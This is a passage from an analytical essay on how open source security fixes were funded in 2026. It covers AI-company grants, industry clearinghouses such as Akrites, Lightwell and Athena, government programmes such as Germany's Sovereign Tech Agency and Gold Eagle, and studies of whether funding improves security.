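Another reply is that users gain most from the fixes. The flaws were in the code before AI companies found them, and a bank that installs a fix prevents its own losses. AWS accepts part of this reasoning, since it says it gave partly because its cloud services depend on open source. In the example of 1,000 firms that would each gain $500, it would be odd to bill only the company that found the flaw.

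The two sides are partly arguing about different costs. AI companies have the stronger obligation to pay for sorting the reports their tools generate, because they could reduce that cost by checking findings first or limiting how many they send. Users have the stronger reason to pay for repairs and releases. Users would also pay some of an AI company's share through higher prices for its models.

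### Depending on a donor that sells the tool

A maintainer who spends six months building automation around a free agent may then have to either pay for the agent or rebuild without it. The plans cost $200 a month in early 2026, which comes to $2,400 a year, and nearly half of the maintainers in Tidelift's survey earned nothing. OpenAI can end its programme at any time. Under Anthropic's current offer, described in *Thank you for everything you ship*, a maintainer's earlier paid plan resumes when the free period ends unless they cancel.

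In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Jim Zemlin (2026), who heads the Linux Foundation, argues that free access is essential because advanced security used to be a luxury for organisations with large budgets, and maintainers will adopt the new tools widely only if they cost nothing. But wide adoption also gives the seller more future customers. A company that sells scanning has less reason to fund work that reduces the need for it, such as removing old code.

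Projects can limit the risk. Drupal's team sorts about 40,000 old security emails with models that run on its own computers, which keeps sensitive reports private and doesn't depend on a donor. OpenAI tells maintainers they can use its credits with other companies' coding tools, though the credits still pay for OpenAI's models.

### Six-month grants

Rust, PHP, Drupal and FreeBSD all received grants for about six months. Short grants have some merit when the tools change so quickly. Drupal's team expected to spend most of its effort finding and fixing flaws, but concluded within six weeks that the way reports arrived needed more attention. But a longer grant with flexible aims would have allowed the same change, and Alpha-Omega's agreements are already flexible.

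Short-term jobs also limit who can take them. Dusch could take the PHP job because an employer agreed to a leave of absence. In 2024, Alpha-Omega gave FreeBSD a grant of $137,500 for about six months, which paid for two audits and for developers to fix the problems found, according to FreeBSD's *Security Audits*. Two years later, FreeBSD needed another grant for similar work. Farriss argues that security and release work needs lasting funding that the community controls.

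### Who chooses the projects

Alpha-Omega takes applications every quarter. According to its *How to Apply*, staff help promising applicants write a work plan in the second month and decide in the third, and recipients must publish monthly reports. The process is fairly open, but it favours projects with someone free to write proposals and attend meetings. OpenAI decides who gets free subscriptions at its "sole discretion".

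Selecting projects by popularity can also leave out those that need more help. Anthropic's first subscription offer was for projects with at least 5,000 GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, or a million monthly npm downloads. A compression library that other programs install automatically might meet neither threshold, although Anthropic invited maintainers of such code to apply anyway. The current rules are better because they also count how many packages depend on a project. GitHub invited OpenClaw, an AI agent, to its fourth session because it was the fastest-growing project on the platform, and 12 of the 50 participants worked on AI or related systems.

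Some projects get help from several donors. aiohttp took part in both Patch the Planet and GitHub's fund, while Python received money from Anthropic and help from Trail of Bits engineers. Both projects are important, but each extra programme for them leaves less for projects that no donor has noticed. Grants to language foundations may do more for those projects, because the foundations' engineers can look for neglected packages without waiting for an application. The PHP Foundation has asked its new team to support projects with only a few maintainers and to find solutions for those with no maintainers.

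## How companies that use open source pay for shared or private fixes

A grant from an AI company can improve a project, but a bank or telecoms company also needs the repaired code to reach its own systems. In 2026 many companies that use open source began to pay for this, either by pooling money and engineers to repair packages for everyone or by subscribing to a vendor that repairs them for its customers. Poireault counts at least five such projects and coalitions that appeared within two months.

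### How the Akrites pool works

The main pool is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation (2026) launched on 25 June with 20 founding members, including AWS, Anthropic, OpenAI, Citi, JPMorganChase and Vodafone. The idea comes from the emergency team proposed in the 2022 Mobilization Plan. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of both Akrites and OpenSSF, says in TFiR's *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours* that the team never got started because the problem did not seem urgent. In 2026, companies with access to the strongest AI models began finding large numbers of flaws in code they didn't own, and most had no plan for passing them on.

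Each member of Akrites pays a fee that depends on its membership tier and lends one to ten engineers (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). If all 20 founders lend them full-time, Akrites will have 20 to 200 engineers. At the FreeBSD grant's rate of $167,000 per person-year, they would cost $3.3 million to $33 million a year. Even the lower figure is more than the $2.75 million proposed in the Mobilization Plan for its emergency team's first year. Alpha-Omega, which helps manage the $12.5 million grant round of March 2026, is also providing seed money, but the launch announcement does not state how much.

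A company that finds a flaw can send it to Akrites' shared response team instead of the maintainer. The team checks that the flaw is real, discards duplicates, prepares a patch and then coordinates the disclosure. Perron (2026), the team's director, confirms these steps in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* and adds that the team will normally have a patch ready before it discloses anything. The team intends to involve maintainers early and to use a project's own reporting process where one exists. It also wants to work with the private mailing list that gives Linux distributions early access to fixes. If the maintainer accepts the fix, it goes into the original project.

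By August, Akrites had received thousands of reports, and Robinson estimated that 30% were duplicates. At Robinson's figure of two to eight hours of triage per report, removing the duplicates would save maintainers 600 to 2,400 hours for every 1,000 reports. The team also saves them time by rejecting false reports. But these savings depend on finders using Akrites, and a researcher who wants quick credit for a CVE can still write to the maintainer directly.

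### Maintainer of last resort

Akrites also promises to act as maintainer of last resort by publishing fixes for critical packages that have no active maintainer. This worried some developers. In July someone on a security mailing list repeated a rumour that Akrites would publish its own version of any project that didn't fix its code fast enough. Wheeler (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, replied that the role applies only to packages that nobody is maintaining. Wheeler works for the Linux Foundation, though not on Akrites.

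Akrites would look after such a package, release a fix for the current version and handle disclosures until a real maintainer returned, according to Chainguard's *Expanding Athena*. Robinson told TFiR that the team would also look for an organisation to support the project long term, and that Akrites is encouraging its members to volunteer.

The difficult cases will probably be barely maintained projects. The launch announcement does not define "active". Lasse Collin was still replying to messages and accepting changes when Jia Tan began to help with XZ, so XZ would presumably have counted as actively maintained. Akrites will also need permission to publish under a package's existing name, because most users would never notice a repaired copy under a new one. A registry that grants this permission too easily could give it to an attacker, which is roughly how XZ was compromised.

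Mbed TLS may be an early test. If no new team takes over from its departing maintainers, Akrites would have to decide whether the library is critical enough to adopt.

The promise covers only the latest version of a package. A bank that runs a five-year-old version would have to upgrade to use the fix, or pay someone to backport it.

### What Akrites has done since September

Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September 2026. There appears to be no public confirmation that it has, and no published count of fixes. Chainguard's web page *The industry coalition to protect open source software from AI attacks*, which lists news as recent as 5 November, still describes Akrites as "spinning up" its response team, though that sentence may be out of date.

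Some work may not be public yet, because a response team that keeps flaws confidential has little to show until it discloses them. Chainguard gives 28 September as the date of the first disclosures from its own coalition, Athena, which is supposed to pass many of its fixes to Akrites. So far, the only evidence for Akrites is its plans and its members' commitments. It has no track record comparable to the Core Infrastructure Initiative's.

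### What Lightwell customers buy

IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat sell repaired packages through a service called Lightwell. Red Hat announced it on 28 May as a $5 billion commitment with more than 20,000 engineers. All eleven early adopters it named were banks or payment companies, including Goldman Sachs, Visa and Wells Fargo.

Lightwell went on sale in July with a catalogue of more than 6,500 packages, which Red Hat expects to grow to millions. Subscribers receive signed, ready-to-use copies of the repaired packages, along with the source code and a list of components. Lightwell also backports fixes to old versions, which addresses the common fear that an update will break something, since a bank, for example, can keep the version it has already tested.

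A second service, Lightwell Clearinghouse Premier, lets customers report a flaw in confidence and request a fix for the version they run. The flaw stays secret for a set period. So far only financial companies can join, but IBM and Red Hat plan to admit government, healthcare and telecoms organisations later.

Red Hat submits its security fixes to the original projects, whose maintainers can accept or reject them. The July announcement gives neither a deadline for submitting a fix nor the length of the secret period. Máirín Duffy, an engineer at Red Hat, told Poireault that Lightwell's mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's enterprise customers "where open-source package versions are at risk today".

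IBM and Red Hat have not published a breakdown of the $5 billion or said how long it will last. Divided among 20,000 engineers, it comes to $250,000 each, or about 18 months of work at FreeBSD's rate. The total could therefore be mostly salaries, many of them for people the companies already employed. IBM and Red Hat also expect to earn the money back from subscriptions, and they don't have to pay any outside maintainers, so it is misleading to compare the sum with the March grant round, which was 400 times smaller.

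### How Athena works

Chainguard's Athena coalition combines the two arrangements. Chainguard announced it in June after running it privately, and vets organisations that apply to join. According to SecurityWeek, members send in flaws that their AI models have found and can share them with the whole coalition or a trusted part of it. Chainguard removes duplicates, traces when each flaw entered the code and builds a repaired version, which members can use for 30 days before disclosure.

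On disclosure day, the patches also become available to all customers of Chainguard Libraries, the company's commercial package collection. Other users have to wait for a public fix. If the latest version of the package contains the flaw, Chainguard hands its fix to Akrites, which is meant to get it into the original project. If only older versions contain the flaw, Chainguard publishes the patch files on disclosure day for anyone to use, but non-customers have to build and test the repaired package themselves.

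Athena also gives advance details to security companies so that they can block attacks before a patch is public. Its partners include Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry traffic for many websites, so this could protect a small hospital that has never heard of Athena. However, the companies' filters only stop attacks that pass through them and that they can detect.

By early July, Athena had processed more than 40,000 findings, twice as many as at the announcement three weeks earlier. Chainguard's *Summer of Clearinghouses* counts over 2,000 patches across 500 projects, but calls putting a patch in its own registry "the easy half". Getting the fix accepted upstream is harder. Chainguard said in July that only about 6% of one major programme's findings had led to a fix accepted upstream. It was probably referring to Anthropic, whose figures for May give the same percentage. Chainguard estimates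 that even well-run disclosure might reach half of all projects at best.

| | Akrites | Lightwell | Athena |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants give | Fees and one to ten engineers each | Subscription fees | Findings from members, protection from security partners, fees from customers |
| Who gets fixes first | Not fully disclosed | Subscribers | Members, 30 days before disclosure |
| Fixes for old versions | No | Yes | Yes |
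| What other users get | Fixes to the latest version | Fixes that the original project accepts | Fixes through Akrites, or patch files for old versions |
| Known output | None published | More than 6,500 repaired packages | More than 2,000 patches |

### Why banks join several schemes

Large banks can use more than one arrangement. JPMorganChase helped found Akrites, belongs to Athena and was an early adopter of Lightwell. Finance also has its own alliance, the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance (OSERA), which the Linux Foundation's forum for the financial sector set up in June.

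A bank has reason to join several schemes, because Akrites repairs only current versions while Lightwell and Athena also repair old ones. But the schemes can interfere with each other. SecurityWeek's *Linux Foundation Unveils New Open Source Security Project Akrites* notes that Akrites "walks the same path" as Athena. If two schemes hold details of the same flaw and one discloses it early, attackers can use it against the other's members as well. Five schemes make ten pairs that may have to agree on disclosure dates, and ten schemes would make 45.

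### How a subscription changes the incentives

In the earlier example of 1,000 firms that would each gain $500 from a fix, no single firm would pay the $8,000 that the work still costs after an agent finds the flaw. Suppose a vendor does that work and charges $100 for the repaired version. The vendor breaks even with 80 customers. If 300 firms buy, it takes in $30,000 and each customer is $400 ahead. Nobody has to persuade competitors to contribute, because only paying customers get the fix.

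The other 700 firms then remain exposed and lose $350,000 in benefits between them, even though copying the fix would cost almost nothing. If the vendor shares the fix upstream at once, they are protected, but its customers have less reason to pay. A firm will pay the price *p* only if

*p* ≤ *s* × *b* + *m*

where *b* is the firm's gain from the fix, *s* is the share of that gain that comes from having it before the public does, and *m* is the value of extras such as testing, support and fixes for old versions. With *b* at $500, *s* at 10% and *m* at $50, the firm will pay up to $100. If the vendor keeps the fix private for longer and *s* rises to 30%, the firm will pay up to $200.

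A vendor that earns its money from *s* therefore profits when the public waits for fixes, while one that earns it from *m* can share them immediately and lose little. Red Hat has long made money from *m* by selling support for software that others can get free, and Lightwell's catalogue of repaired old versions mostly fits that model. Athena's 30-day head start and Lightwell's confidential service rely more on *s*. Reputation limits how long a vendor can hold back a fix, and so will EU law that requires manufacturers to share some fixes with maintainers.

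Selling fixes for old versions also has drawbacks, because customers have less reason to upgrade and a backport does not help a project that has stopped supporting the version. Two vendors may also patch the same old library differently, so a bank that switches vendors has to retest it. If a bank that has relied on repaired old versions for years stopped paying, it would have to upgrade many packages at once. Chainguard argues that no clearinghouse can hold its members hostage because they can start sending their findings elsewhere at any time, but doing so would not spare the bank those upgrades.

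Subscriptions also create unpaid work for maintainers. If Lightwell submitted one fix for each of its first 6,500 packages and each fix took an hour to review, maintainers would spend 6,500 hours on reviews, or about 3.6 person-years. At FreeBSD's rate, that would cost around $600,000, or 0.012% of $5 billion. Many packages need more than one fix and some reviews take longer, but even ten times that amount would be a small expense for IBM.

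A vendor could also hire away people who might otherwise maintain the original projects. IBM and Red Hat list upstream maintenance among the tasks of their 20,000 engineers, but they haven't said how many will do it. If 1% worked on it full-time, that would be 200 people, the same number Akrites would have if every founder lent the maximum. Lightwell could do more for upstream projects than the Akrites pool does, or almost nothing, depending on how IBM and Red Hat assign their staff.

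### Why a company would join a pool

If 20 firms in the example split the $8,000 equally, each pays $400 and ends up $100 ahead, while a firm outside the pool pays nothing and ends up $500 ahead. Akrites accepts this free-riding problem by design because its fixes are meant to reach everyone.

Its founders have other reasons to join. A cloud provider or a large bank may gain far more than $500 from a fix, and an AI company can show that it is helping with the reports its models produce. Vendors benefit when the original project accepts a fix, because they no longer have to reapply their own patch to each new version. Members that lend engineers can probably influence which packages get attention first.

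These reasons may sustain the pool for a while, but they do not keep companies committed for long. The money OpenSSL received after Heartbleed, for example, ran out. Akrites demands more than the Core Infrastructure Initiative did, because it asks members for staff as well as money, but a member that loses interest could send one engineer and pay for the lowest tier.

### Whether members should learn of flaws early

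Companies would have a stronger reason to join a pool if members learned of flaws before the public did. Akrites has not fully disclosed what its membership tiers include, but it plans to help operators of critical infrastructure protect their systems before attackers can exploit a flaw, so some of those operators will presumably get early notice.

There is a good security argument for a head start, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In its own experiments, Chainguard turned a security notice into a working attack in under an hour. Few hospitals or banks can install a fix that fast. If some of them install it before it is published, attackers have fewer targets. *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter from Akrites' founders, accordingly commits them to measure success by how many patches users install. Linux distributions have had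 early access to fixes for years.

But the same letter warns that every extra party that knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. Athena's website lists 28 organisations, including Chainguard. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a given flaw during the 30 days, about 2.8% of flaws would leak. The real odds are unknown, and Athena does not send every detail to every member, but any member that receives a repaired package can compare it with the public version and work out what changed.

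Chainguard replies that a pool exposes only the flaws it holds at any given time, so the best protection is to fix and disclose them quickly. Speed does reduce the exposure, but Athena receives so many findings that even a month's worth would be a large pool. It took in about 20,000 in the three weeks after its announcement. At that rate, if each one stayed secret for 30 days, Athena would hold nearly 29,000 at a time. Many would be duplicates or already fixed in the latest version, but the rest would still be a valuable target for thieves.

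Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN.net, doubts that such flaws are secret. He argues that if one person's AI model can find a flaw, an attacker's model can find it too, so keeping it confidential may only delay the fix. One developer replied that this applies mainly to the easy flaws, and that finding the rest takes someone who knows the project and can guide the model. Another suggested publishing each flaw immediately with a draft patch.

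The risk of keeping a flaw secret for a month depends largely on how often different people find the same flaw. Chainguard says findings rarely overlap, which would make a month of secrecy fairly safe. Robinson's estimate of 30% duplicates and the many duplicates in Anthropic's ledger suggest more overlap, and neither count includes attackers, who do not report what they find. Secrecy can also fail without a leak or a second discovery. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before the official disclosure.

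A short head start seems justified for a serious flaw in widely used code, especially if the organisations that get it protect many other people. It is harder to justify for minor flaws, which curl now handles in public. Whoever decides how long a flaw stays secret should not profit from extending that period. Chainguard sets the period for Athena and sells the repaired packages, but it has promised to publish its median time from finding a flaw to fixing it and the share of fixes that the original projects accept. Those figures would help outsiders judge whether the wait serves the public or only Chainguard's customers.

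## What governments pay, and whether funding improves security

A government can pay for a security fix through taxes instead of selling early access, so it doesn't have to keep the fix from anyone. In the example of 1,000 firms that would each gain $500, the fix still costs $8,000 after an agent has found the flaw. A tax of $8 per firm would cover that, and no firm could opt out. Governments also run a lot of open source code. Dries Buytaert, who founded Drupal, argues that they "must help fund Open Source" alongside volunteers and commercial sponsors, because public services depend on it.

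But a tax reaches only one country's firms, so countries can free-ride on each other. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 firms are German. Together they gain $25,000, so Germany benefits even if it pays the whole $8,000. A country with ten of the firms would gain only $5,000 and would not pay alone. Large economies are therefore most likely to pay for the fix, which other countries then get for free.

### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

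Germany's economics ministry launched the Sovereign Tech Fund in October 2022. According to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025), the fund put €23 million into more than 60 projects in its first two years, an average of at most about €380,000 each. In November 2024 it became the Sovereign Tech Agency, which still runs the original fund as its main programme. Reinvantage puts the agency's annual budget at €17 million in 2025. Even at one dollar to the euro, that would pay for just over 100 person-years at FreeBSD's rate of $167,000 each, minus the agency's own staff costs.

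The fund looks for software that is vital to building other software or to computer networking. *An Overview of Cyber Security Funding for Open Source Software* (2024) examined the projects supported by the agency and by an OpenSSF fund, and concluded that neither security nor sustainability alone explains the choices. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a particular project was a good choice.

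According to *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026), the Sovereign Tech Agency's fund commissions specific work rather than giving donations. Its contracts start at €50,000, have no upper limit and run for six to 24 months. In 2023 and 2024 it paid the PHP Foundation €205,000 to replace the system that distributes PHP extensions, update the manual, build a testing tool and arrange a security audit. At curl, it paid for work on 122 known bugs and support for newer versions of the web's main protocol. It also paid for new features at PyPI, upkeep of Ruby's package registry, and a better compiler and package manager for Fortran, which scientists use for weather forecasts and other heavy calculations.

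Unlike AI credits, these contracts can pay wages. But €50,000 is more than three months' pay at FreeBSD's rate, so a maintainer with a day job might have to take leave to earn it. The agency's fellowship, which pays individual developers, probably suits such maintainers better. A third programme looks for vulnerabilities and helps projects deal with them, partly through contractors. One contractor, the software company Neighbourhoodie, set up automated checks for PHP and describes the work in *NH:STA Special Episode with PHP* (2026).

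OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) cites the agency's 2024 audit of PHP to argue that governments should also fund the expertise, testing and maintenance needed to resolve findings safely.

### The proposal for an EU fund

In July 2025 the industry group OpenForum Europe and researchers from Germany's Fraunhofer institutes published a plan for a similar fund covering the whole EU. Linux Magazine's *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Gains Traction* describes it as a way to scale up the German agency, with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz among its partners. The proposed minimum budget is €350 million over seven years, or €50 million a year, which is about three times the German budget. By the European Commission's lowest estimate, open source adds €65 billion to the EU economy each year, so the fund's minimum annual budget would be less than 0.1% of that.

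Besides maintenance and security work, the fund would map which projects depend on which. Such a map might have led someone to XZ before the attacker found it. The fund would also reduce free-riding among EU members, since all of them would contribute. But the EU sets its budget for seven years at a time and the next period starts in 2028, so a fund of this size probably couldn't pay anyone before then.

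### Gold Eagle

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds, and the White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) promised a system to "receive and patch" vulnerabilities using the government's "existing authorities and resources". Its announcement mentions no money for maintainers or anyone else who writes fixes. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) adds that the programme does not order companies to fix anything.

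In August the US cybersecurity agency CISA described Gold Eagle as software that takes in vulnerability reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that pass become cases in VINCE, an existing system for coordinated disclosure, according to ExecutiveGov. As far as the public record shows, Gold Eagle does not pay for repairs.

Coordination could still save maintainers time, but only on reports that pass through the system. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes several experts who expect most researchers to keep writing directly to maintainers. Suppose a tenth of a project's reports came through Gold Eagle and 30% of those were duplicates, the share Robinson estimates for Akrites. Removing the duplicates would cut the project's total reports by 3%.

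The clearinghouse may also be short of staff. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the Carnegie Mellon University team that handles VINCE cases has too few funded analysts for a programme of this size. Reports could wait for weeks or months in a database that foreign governments would like to break into. She argues on Luta Security's website that finding bugs "was never the bottleneck" and that governments should fund the maintainers who fix them.

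The experts were more hopeful about what happens after a fix exists. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, said government has an important job in telling people about flaws and what to do about them. For instance, a power company that can't patch an old control system needs advice on how else to protect it.

### Funding and security practices

Whether governments should spend more depends on what the money achieves, and few researchers have measured that. *O$$ Security* (2024), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, was an early attempt. It used a program to search about 1,000 of the most popular packages on each of PyPI and npm for signs of funding, such as a GitHub Sponsors page or a contract with Tidelift. It then compared the packages' scores on OpenSSF's Scorecard, an automated test that rates security practices from 0 to 10. Among other things,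 Scorecard checks whether a project has a security policy, tests its code automatically and signs its releases.

| Source of funding | Average score, PyPI | Average score, npm |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 5.17 | 4.30 |
| Any | 5.58 | 4.26 |
| GitHub Sponsors, individual developers | 5.52 | 4.31 |
| GitHub Sponsors, organisations | 6.01 | 5.68 |
| Open Collective, a fundraising platform | 6.36 | 5.42 |
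| Tidelift | 6.55 | 4.34 |

DFRLab answers "kind of" to the question of whether more money leads to better security. Python packages with any funding scored 0.41 points higher than those without, a statistically significant difference, but there was no difference on npm. Python packages with one source of funding scored 5.25, barely more than those with none, while the 60 with two sources averaged 6.41.

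Even that may be generous, because the study recorded only whether a package had funding, not how much. It counted a maintainer with a single $5 sponsor as funded, but could count one on a full salary from Google as unfunded because its program did not look for employers. Scorecard also measures security practices rather than results. Adding a file called SECURITY.md would change the score, but an audit that removed ten serious flaws might not. Tidelift requires its maintainers to have a security policy, so part of its effect comes from maintainers meeting the terms of their contracts.

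Tidelift followed 26 projects for 20 months while paying their maintainers to improve on particular Scorecard checks. These projects' scores rose steadily, while those of other projects stayed flat or fell. But 55% of the maintainers were neutral about continuing this work without the payments or unlikely to do so. Tidelift was evaluating its own programme, and it is unclear how it chose the comparison projects.

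### What the German contracts changed

In July 2026, Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the Sovereign Tech Agency, made a more careful attempt to measure the funding's effect. The study covers 12 code repositories from four of the fund's earliest projects (PyPI, curl, RubyGems and Fortran). Activity might have changed anyway, so Domenech Burin used a method called generalised synthetic control to estimate what would have happened without the money, rather than simply comparing activity before and after each contract.

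The study compared the funded repositories with 62 unfunded ones that were similar in features such as how many packages depend on them. A statistical model was used to identify patterns in the unfunded repositories' activity since 2015 and measure how closely each funded repository had followed those patterns before its contract. Continuing the patterns past the contract date gave an estimate of each funded repository's activity without funding. The effect of the money is the difference between its actual activity and that estimate.

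The model measures the gap on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate *d* converts to a percentage change as follows:

change = 100 × (*e*^*d* − 1)

For commits, the individual changes that developers record in the code, *d* was 0.89, which is an increase of about 144%.

| Activity per quarter | Estimated change | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +144% | Yes |
| Proposed changes | +138% | Yes |
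| Accepted changes | +176% | Yes |
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | Yes |
| Closed issues | +127% | No |
| Contributors | +3% | No |
| Releases | −48% | No, but close |

The fund seems to have paid for a lot of work by existing contributors, but it didn't bring in new ones, and new issues may have arrived faster than the projects could close them. The apparent fall in releases is surprising but may mean little, because the model fitted releases poorly even in the years before the contracts. Domenech Burin concludes that money alone does not remove the shortage of maintainers' time, although the agency's other programmes may help more with that.

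None of these numbers measures security. A contract that pays for programming will nearly always produce more commits, and rewriting a manual page can count as much as fixing a dangerous flaw. The estimates are also imprecise and come from four of the 187 projects in the fund's portfolio. Domenech Burin did the analysis as an employee of the funder, but published the code and reported the disappointing results along with the good ones.

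### Why simple comparisons mislead

Funders do not choose projects at random. Some prefer active, well-run projects, which have someone free to write an application. Others go looking for trouble. Wheeler and Khakimov (2015), in *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments*, for instance, used metrics to identify widely used software that had received too little security analysis. In both cases the funded projects differ from the rest before any money arrives, so a comparison afterwards mixes two things:

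observed gap = effect of the money + gap that would have existed anyway

Suppose a grant raises any project's security score by one point and the average unfunded project scores 5. If a funder picks strong projects that would have scored 6 without help, they end up at 7, and the grant appears to have added two points instead of one. If it picks weak projects that would have scored 3, they end up at 4, and the grant appears to have lowered their scores by a point.

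The 0.41-point difference among Python packages could therefore come entirely from good projects attracting sponsors. Comparing a project with its own past doesn't isolate the effect of funding either, because funders often arrive just after a disaster, when volunteers and researchers are also focused on the project, as happened at OpenSSL after Heartbleed.

Domenech Burin's matching removes some of this bias, but it can't account for factors missing from the data, such as how vulnerable a project was or whether a key maintainer was about to quit. A better comparison group would be projects that the agency shortlisted but could not afford to fund. Domenech Burin could not use these projects because they had not consented to having their data used for research.

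### A trial that could settle the question

The most convincing test would be a randomised trial. A funder would first pay for the few projects too important to leave to chance, then draw lots among the other applicants that met its standards. It would ask all of these applicants, when they applied, to agree to share data. Since the funder couldn't afford to support everyone, drawing lots would be no less fair than choosing between similar applications. Projects that share a maintainer would have to enter the draw as one, because funding one would probably help the others.

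A trial of a few hundred projects could measure how quickly they release fixes for serious flaws, but disasters like Heartbleed are too rare for it to show whether funding prevents them. AI agents also make a more direct test affordable. Independent researchers could run the same model with the same computing budget on every project at the start of the trial and two years later, without knowing which projects were funded, and count the serious flaws they confirmed. They should repeat the test a year after the grants end to see whether any improvement lasted.

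The number of projects depends on how large an effect the funder wants to be able to detect. Suppose the outcome is the share of projects that release a fix for a serious flaw within 30 days. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

projects, where *p*₁ is the share without funding and *p*₂ the share with it. If funding raises the share from 50% to 65%, *n* is 167. At the German fund's minimum of €50,000 per contract, the grants would cost €8.4 million, about half of the agency's budget for 2025. If funding raises the share only to 55%, each group needs about 1,560 projects and the grants cost €78 million, which only something like the proposed EU fund could afford.

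Adding a third group that received AI credits instead of cash would show whether credits can substitute for paid reviewers, which matters because AI companies give mostly in-kind support. DFRLab considers a randomised trial the best design but warns of practical difficulties, such as deciding whom to pay in a project with no formal leadership. A funder that refused to choose recipients by lottery could score its applicants and compare those just above the funding cut-off with those just below.

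### Which projects to pay

Until someone runs such a trial, funders have to choose projects on weaker evidence, and which projects they choose can matter as much as how much they spend. For example, the PyPI model by Tsakpinis and colleagues multiplies the possible rise in a package's maintenance score by the number of packages that rely on it.

A neglected package can be a better choice for funding than a more popular one because it has more room to improve. If benefit is the number of points gained times the number of packages that rely on it, raising a package with 30,000 dependents from 9 to the maximum score of 10 yields a benefit of 30,000. Raising one with 10,000 dependents from 4 to 10 yields 60,000.

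The researchers used the model to compare several ways of choosing which packages to support, assuming that support always raises a package's score to 10. One was PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, which here favours packages that other important packages depend on. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open source packages, also runs a fund for widely reused ones.

| Packages supported | Number | Share of the possible benefit | Average share per package |
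|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with the model | 730 | 80.0% | 0.11% |
| Chosen with PageRank | 730 | 69.7% | 0.10% |
| Ecosyste.ms | 97 | 25.9% | 0.27% |
| Tidelift | 277 | 22.7% | 0.08% |
| GitHub Sponsors | 20,433 | 27.9% | 0.001% |

If bringing any package up to full marks cost $50,000, the 730 packages chosen with the model would cost $36.5 million. The 20,433 packages in the GitHub Sponsors group would cost just over $1 billion and bring about a third of the benefit, so each dollar would achieve one-eightieth as much. The Ecosyste.ms list has a higher average benefit per package than the 730 because it is short and includes some of the most heavily used packages. The average falls as a list grows because the best choices come first.

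These benefits are simulated, and nobody has checked them against what happened to projects that received support. The real cost per package varies widely, and some maintainers don't want the money or have no time to earn it. The maintenance score counts only recent activity, so a small, finished library that works well can look neglected. If the model had covered software like XZ, it could still have failed to flag XZ because Jia Tan's steady contributions would have made the project look healthy.

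The best list also depends on the funder's aim. If the aim is to prevent collapse rather than improve maintenance, PageRank does slightly better than the model's own list, covering 84.6% of the possible damage compared with 82.2%. Only 425 packages appear on both lists. A government would presumably care most about preventing collapse. It would also need to know which packages its hospitals and power stations use, and PyPI's data cannot show that.

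### Objections to state funding

One worry is political control, since a government that pays a project can attach conditions or threaten to stop paying. In October 2025, for example, the Python Software Foundation withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government grant because the terms restricted diversity programmes across the whole foundation. *Funding Open Source like public infrastructure* supports Buytaert's proposal "for every country other than the United States". Some developers might also fear that a government would ask for a hidden weakness in exchange for funding.

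Supporters can reply that open source limits what a funder can do, since anyone can read the code and continue the project elsewhere under its licence. The German contracts also list the work in advance, which leaves less room for later demands. These are good protections for a project with several maintainers and more than one source of income. Three months after the Python Software Foundation turned down the grant, Anthropic gave it the same amount, but a maintainer working alone might have no other offer. The XZ backdoor also shows that making code public doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice sabotage.

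Governments also change their minds about spending. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the US should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships with industry instead of creating Gold Eagle. He said Congress had already given CISA the job before the Trump administration cut the agency back. The German fund's contracts last two years at most, which is still up to four times as long as the six-month grants, funded by AI companies, that Rust and PHP received. A seven-year EU fund could commit money for longer. But companies cut their budgets too, so a project is probably safest with both kinds of funder.

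The last objection is that taxpayers in one country pay for software that the whole world uses, which creates pressure to favour local developers. *Can open source secure Europe's digital infrastructure?*, from the Spanish think tank Real Instituto Elcano, argues that Europe should fund critical components and set governance requirements, because it otherwise relies on infrastructure whose managers may not share its interests. A government can reasonably start with the code its own country depends on. Limiting the money to its own citizens would be a mistake, because the person who can review and accept a patch to a German hospital's software may live in Brazil, and paying someone in Berlin instead would not give them that authority.

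## The PHP flaws of October 2026 and who paid to fix them

German public money paid for an audit that led to the first signs of one of the worst open source flaws of 2026. The flaw was in PHP, a programming language that web servers use to build pages. Facebook, Wikipedia and Etsy use PHP or began with it, according to *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026). OpenSSF says roughly 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP.

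On 21 October 2026 the PHP project fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. One was in how PHP handles running out of memory, and the other was in what it leaves behind after a fatal error. Under the right conditions, either could let someone without an account run code on the server. On one common type of server, attackers could exploit the memory flaw under PHP's default settings, whatever program the website ran. The flaws affected every version since 2012, according to Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*.

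### From the 2024 audit to the August reports

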